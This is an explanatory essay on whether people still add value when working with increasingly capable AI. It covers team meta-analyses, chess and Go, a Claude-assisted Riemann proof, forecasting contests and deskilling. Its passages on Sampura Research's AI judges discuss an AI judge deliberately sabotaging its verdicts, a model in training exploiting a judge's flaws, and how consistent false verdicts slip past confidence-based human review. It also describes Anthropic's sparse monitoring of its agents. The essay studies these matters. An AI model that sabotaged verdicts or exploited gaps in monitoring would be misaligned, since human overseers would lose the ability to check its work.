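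The tool could still help overall despite the size of these losses. At the middle of each range, a very misleading prediction reduced nurses' performance about 1.8 times as much as a very accurate one improved it. As a rough guide, the tool would help on average if good predictions outnumbered bad ones by more than two to one, which a highly accurate AI would easily achieve. But hospitals often keep a nurse in the process to catch the AI's rare failures, and the nurses in the study became worse at this when they could see its prediction.

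### Limits of short tasks with known answers

These experiments give better evidence about how people work with an AI when they first use it than about how they work with it over time. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reports that a typical study in the 2024 meta-analysis had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only ten of the 74 studies had any conditions in which people found out whether they had been right. The average effect, compared with the better of the human or the AI working alone, was +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither is clearly different from zero.

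Feedback made more difference when the AI explained its answers. Explanations with feedback were associated with a result of +0.30, and explanations without feedback with −0.31. People may need to see an AI proved wrong a few times before they can tell a good explanation from a merely convincing one. However, none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so another difference between the studies could explain this. In the fact-checking study, practice made the raters more accurate but took away the benefit of the AI's help, which suggests that learning can have mixed effects.

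Many participants had no special knowledge of the task. In 164 of the 370 comparisons in the 2024 meta-analysis, the participants were crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay. Trained participants might contribute more, but the kidney trial suggests that training does not guarantee this when the AI performs much better than they do.

Large capability gaps are rare in this evidence. In the 2024 meta-analysis, when the AI was stronger, it outperformed the average participant by roughly 1.3 standard deviations. If scores were normally distributed, about one in ten participants would have matched it without help. Researchers know much less about teams in which no human could match the AI.

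Such teams will be harder to study because the experiments need a known correct answer. In the fact-checking study, three human raters decided what counted as correct. If raters like these were right 97% of the time, an AI that never made a mistake would score only 97%, because the raters' mistakes would be counted as its own. A person who shared those mistakes would then seem to be correcting the AI. Jain and colleagues expect reliable answers to become harder to collect as AI improves, and note that some questions, such as moral ones, may already lack them.

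The standard design also leaves out work that neither party can do alone, because it compares the team's score with each party's separate score. The 2024 meta-analysis, for example, could not have included a problem that a person and an AI solved together after each had failed alone. The evidence could therefore understate the benefits of the most ambitious kinds of collaboration.

### Sampura Research's bet on human strengths

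Jain has since left Google to help found Sampura Research, a nonprofit betting that people will have strengths AI lacks for many years to come. In August 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* described it as a challenge to the practice of using AI to oversee AI. Sampura plans to build "judges", systems that assess whether an AI has behaved correctly and as people intended. A judge might consult a person when its AI component is unsure, much as the fact-checking system did. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that the founders have raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, and will publish a leaderboard comparing their judge with human reviewers and with AI alone.

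Jain and colleagues had already given three reasons to expect people to remain useful. First, AI is uneven and may keep unexpected weaknesses even in fields where it is better than people overall, so an AI in training that learns to exploit an AI judge's flaws might still fail to fool a person. Second, they argue that people are by definition the authority on their own preferences, which keep changing. Third, a capable AI judge might deliberately sabotage its assessments, so people need some way to check it.

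The argument from preferences is the hardest for better AI to overturn, but it supports having people decide what an AI should do, not having them check facts. Whether they can tell if the AI has done what they decided depends instead on their accuracy. The argument from uneven ability is a prediction, and it may hold in some fields for much longer than in others.

NDTV Profit notes that AI may already be better than people at spotting vulnerabilities in models, and that the gap may widen. Staff at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, object to general safety benchmarks and, according to newmoney's *«Είμαστε ένα βήμα πριν χάσουμε τον έλεγχο»*, want AI tested in specific real uses, as drug companies test medicines. An AI judge that did well on a general leaderboard could still be poor at assessing medical advice to children. People also disagree about what some verdicts should be,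 such as whether a companion chatbot has made someone too dependent on it.

Another objection, from a reader's comment on an earlier summary of *Human-AI Complementarity*, the fact-checking research by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, is that people can be manipulated, so human control exposes an AI to more manipulation than control built into the logic of its decisions. The point about human weakness is fair, but the objection assumes that somebody knows how to build the right logic into the AI.

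Consulting people only when the AI is unsure is also a weak defence against sabotage. The fact-checking study measured confidence by whether the AI's repeated attempts agreed. This can reveal that an AI is confused, but an AI judge that gave the same false verdict every time would appear completely confident, and no person would see the case.

A judge could guard against this by also sending people a random sample of its confident verdicts. In the fact-checking study, people checking such a sample would have found about one error in every 13 sentences. If the AI were right 99% of the time and the people 80%, they would object to about 20 correct verdicts for every error in the sample, and someone would have to work out which objections were right.

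## Fields in which AI has overtaken human experts

Few experiments on human–AI teams have used an AI that none of the participants could match. Chess players have worked with such systems for about 20 years, and mathematicians, forecasters and AI researchers have recently begun to. Their game results, contest scores and working records partly show what people still contributed as the systems improved.

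### Human–engine teams in chess

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both could consult a computer during the game. The match ended 3–3, according to Kasparov's essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. In the computer-assisted match, both players had a machine to calculate tactics, so Kasparov no longer gained much from being better at calculating them.

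"Freestyle" tournaments later allowed any combination of people and chess programs, known as engines. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won one in 2005 with three ordinary computers, although some of their opponents were grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov attributed the win to their skill in choosing what the engines should examine, and concluded that a good method of working with a machine could matter more than strength at chess.

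In the 2014 Freestyle Battle, human–engine chess teams won 53 games and engines alone won 42, according to Kevin Kelly's book *The Inevitable* (2016). These totals are not adjusted for the number of entrants of each kind. At a similar event in 2017, an engine playing alone came first and the best human–engine team came third. One tournament is not enough to establish exactly when engines overtook the teams, but the teams' lead seems to have lasted about a decade.

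By then, chess engines were far stronger than any person. The highest rating a human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, while the best engines are rated around 3600 on lists based on games between computers. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but under the standard formula, a player rated 700 points lower has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(700/400)), or 1.7%. Someone that much weaker can improve an engine's play only by knowing when to distrust it. In 2005 a person could learn which engine was unreliable in which kind of position, but better engines probably left fewer such weaknesses to learn.

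People still influenced chess games when they teamed up with an engine. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) found that human players tend to steer towards positions with fewer reasonable options, and that they did so even in these teams. This affected the style of play, but not necessarily the result.

Correspondence chess players take days over a move, and their international federation lets them use engines. The great majority of top-level games now end in draws. Perhaps the players add nothing to their engines, or perhaps engine-assisted players make so few losing mistakes that nobody, however skilful, can win many games. A player who drew 95 games out of 100 and won the other five would score 52.5%, which corresponds to a lead of only 17 rating points. To find out which explanation is right, organisers would have to enter engines with no human partner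 and give them the same time to think.

### Guiding the Riemann proof

Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that some mathematicians call a preview of "centaur science". Chess players used "centaur" for teams of humans and chess engines.

In a letter in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Levent Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. He started from two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified problem, then guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. Claude increasingly took over from there.

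Alpöge and Claude built on a 1969 argument in which Sergei Stepanov proved a counterpart of the Riemann Hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge reports finding a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and says Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, suggesting √*X* transformations for a sum of length *X*. Alpöge says that, of Claude's dozens of such contributions, this one would most astonish other mathematicians.

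Alpöge's account is the main evidence, but it is limited. According to a footnote, the description of the parts Claude worked out relies on a machine-written summary and may make no sense. Alpöge has also not disclosed the prompts or how much computing was used. It is therefore hard to tell whether Claude needed a guide who had prepared for this problem for years or only someone to keep it working.

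An earlier attempt gives a rough comparison. In August 2026, Jarred Sumner of Anthropic asked Claude to work on the hypothesis and guided the investigation. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic reports that it found a new partial result as a by-product. Alpöge's greater knowledge of the subject may explain why the later attempt succeeded, but Alpöge could also build on newer mathematics, since the letter's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6.

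The August paper, Claude (2026), lists Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification. Alpöge and another mathematician, Ralph Furman, independently rederived the result, explained how it related to earlier work and took responsibility for communicating it. A person can take that responsibility without being better at mathematics than Claude, but explaining the result takes ability, and Claude was still weak at explanation in November. When Alpöge asked for a written version of the Riemann proof, Claude produced 250,000 pages that Alpöge called unreadable.

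Terence Tao expects more of mathematicians' work to be "proof digestion", which includes explaining, refereeing and finding the right proof of a result. In a lecture quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), he argues that mathematicians should give more credit for this work and less for being first to prove something. His argument concerns what mathematicians should value, and does not show that people will remain better than AI at digesting proofs.

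### Research that Claude leads

Anthropic also uses Claude to develop AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposes to publish regular figures on how much of this work AI does. Its index uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth of the six levels, a person closely directs AI through large parts of a task. At the fifth, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

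Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude either collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

The index records only who does the work, so it cannot show whether Claude and researchers do better together than either would alone. Claude could lead a task because it is cheaper or faster than a researcher of equal skill. The estimate is also uncertain, because Anthropic built it from internal messages and documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to assess AI's work. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration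 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

If people keep the role of setting research direction, they need to be good at choosing what to try next. Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing the next step is a smaller matter than deciding what the research is for, but AI is starting to take on some of the work of directing research as well as doing it.

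Supervision has changed as well. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. One automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another reviewed the agents' transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, or one to two in every thousand. About 50 of those went to people each week, which implies that people read roughly one transcript in every one to two million. They can still investigate a serious problem, but only if an automated system flags it first.

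### Forecasting contests

Forecasters have much better records of how people and AI compare. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems, or "bots". It scores their predictions once the outcomes are known. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these average scores per question, where a negative number means that the bots did worse:

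| Contest | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as last summer's about 94% of the time. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

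Other comparisons favour AI slightly more. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts AI level with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of prediction. So AI has caught up with the best human forecasters but has not clearly passed them.

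This should be the best situation for a mixed team, because neither partner is much weaker. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. The Metaculus contests did not score such a combination separately, but they may have tested one unintentionally. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, points out that professional forecasters use language models too. If they did so in these contests, the summer result was a tie between people with AI and AI alone.

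The review also cites an experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues with 991 people. Those who used an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, forecast 24–28% more accurately than those who used a weaker chatbot that did not make predictions. Even an assistant instructed to be overconfident improved people's forecasts. This is good evidence that AI can augment human forecasters, but it does not show whether people using the AI forecast better than the AI alone.

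How much a human-AI team could gain depends on how correlated their errors are. If two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation *ρ*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the squared error by (1 + *ρ*)/2. In the tests of GPT-5 described earlier, the correlation between human and AI errors on ForecastBench was 0.96, so averaging would reduce the squared error by only 2%. For predicting the results of social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22, so averaging would reduce it by 39%.

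Neither human forecasters nor AI expected the Riemann proof. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. When someone asked Claude how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within 40 days, it gave a probability of 0.05%.

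AI's speed may matter more than its judgement in deciding what people do next. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. For one question, the company's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. The essay suggests that working out how to use accurate forecasts in real decisions may now be the harder problem.

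### Learning from a stronger system

People can also learn from a superhuman AI. This could narrow the capability gap, though it does not immediately make them useful to the AI.

The largest body of evidence comes from professional Go. After the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, professionals began to study the moves of superhuman programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. For each move, the study used a Go program to compare the player's chance of winning with the chance if they had played the program's preferred move. Players' decisions improved significantly after superhuman AI arrived. They also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these were better than earlier novel moves.

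Go players may have improved partly by memorising the AI's opening moves. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines 749,190 moves from around the time a strong Go program became public and finds the largest gains early in the game. Memory helps most at that stage, but players are also most uncertain then about which move is best. Younger players improved more than older ones.

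Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people chess ideas they did not already have. They looked inside AlphaZero for patterns of activity that corresponded to particular ways of playing, and kept those that were rare in human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar puzzles, and attempted a new set.

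All four grandmasters matched AlphaZero's choices more often afterwards. Their average rose from about 24% to 46%, with the largest improvement from 0% to 42% and the smallest from 38% to 44%. The result suggests that the best human players can learn some superhuman knowledge. But each grandmaster solved only a few dozen puzzles and there was no comparison group, so luck or practice could account for some of the gain. The researchers had also selected ideas that were easy to teach, so the study cannot show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

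An AI that is strong overall can still have weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit the mistakes of KataGo, a leading Go program. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Expert human players could then learn the method and win without a computer's help. People had played against these programs for years without noticing the weakness, so they needed another AI to show them where their own judgement was better.

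### Partners suited to weaker players

An alternative is to adapt the AI to the person. A normal chess engine chooses each move assuming it will also choose the next one. That can go badly wrong if a much weaker player has to follow up an attack that depends on a series of exact moves.

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) trained strong chess engines to allow for weaker partners in two forms of team chess. The weaker partners were engines that imitate human players of modest ability. In the first form, a coin toss before each turn decides which partner moves. In the second, one partner names a type of piece and the other decides how to move it.

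The adapted engines beat a leading AlphaZero-style engine at these games when both had weak partners, although they were worse at ordinary chess. Similarly, in the model by Amin, Yin and Khanna, a less accurate adviser can make a better team. Some of the engines' advantage may have come from setting traps for the weak player on the other side rather than from helping their own partner.

This design solves a problem that exists only because the rules require the weaker partner to make some of the moves. Without that requirement, the best engine would play every move. Adapted partners are therefore most useful where people have a reason to take part regardless of how well they perform, such as wanting to learn or being required to by law.

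### Loss of skill

Working with AI can also make people worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI for detecting growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, still did some examinations without the AI. The share of these examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% in the three months after. If the patients in the two periods were similar, the doctors had begun to miss adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

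That is a large loss for such a short time, and the study did not assign examinations to AI at random. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, also below their earlier rate without it. AI assistance usually raises detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it does not establish how much skill the doctors lost.

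A randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish school pupils gives stronger evidence about learners. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) found that, compared with pupils who never had a chatbot, those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm. The pupils with the ordinary chatbot had failed to acquire a skill, whereas the endoscopists may have lost one. The result is relevant to the missing junior loop because learners like these would be the next generation of experts.

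Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, build the distinction between helping and teaching into an AI's objective. Their coach helps a person fly a racing drone in a simulator. At each moment the drone carries out

*λ* × (expert action) + (1 − *λ*) × (learner's action),

where *λ* runs from 0 for no help to 1 for full control by the AI. An ordinary copilot would choose *λ* to produce the best flight. The coach's goal is for the learner to fly well if it stopped helping now, so it sometimes lets the learner crash. In an assistance game, human and AI share one reward. Here their rewards differ on purpose, because the learner would happily accept more help than is good for learning.

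The study compared the new coach with two others in a test with 33 people. After 40 minutes of training, its learners had reduced their lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for the others. So a very capable AI need not erode skill. But its designers have to accept worse results during training, which an employer who pays for each day's output may not want to do.

### Clear scores and stable goals

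Chess, Go and forecasting have scores that everyone accepts, and a computer can check whether a proof is valid. Clear measures like these make AI easier to train, because it can try something, see the result and improve. They also make it easier to notice when AI has overtaken people. In fields without clear measures, such as teaching or diplomacy, AI might be further behind, or it might already be ahead without anyone being able to prove it.

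The goal of chess, checkmate, also stayed the same between 1997 and 2017, so the human partner in a chess team, unlike a patient deciding on treatment, had no changing wishes to explain to the AI. The disappearance of the human contribution in chess is therefore good evidence about tasks that only require finding the best move, but weak evidence about tasks in which people are still working out what they want.

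Even in chess, people lost only the job of choosing the strongest move. They still play and watch one another because they want to see a human contest. In mathematics and AI research, much of the human role has moved to choosing problems, setting a direction and interpreting the results. Some of that work depends on what people want, such as which diseases to study first, but some is skilled judgement about what is likely to succeed, and people could lose their advantage in that as they did in chess.
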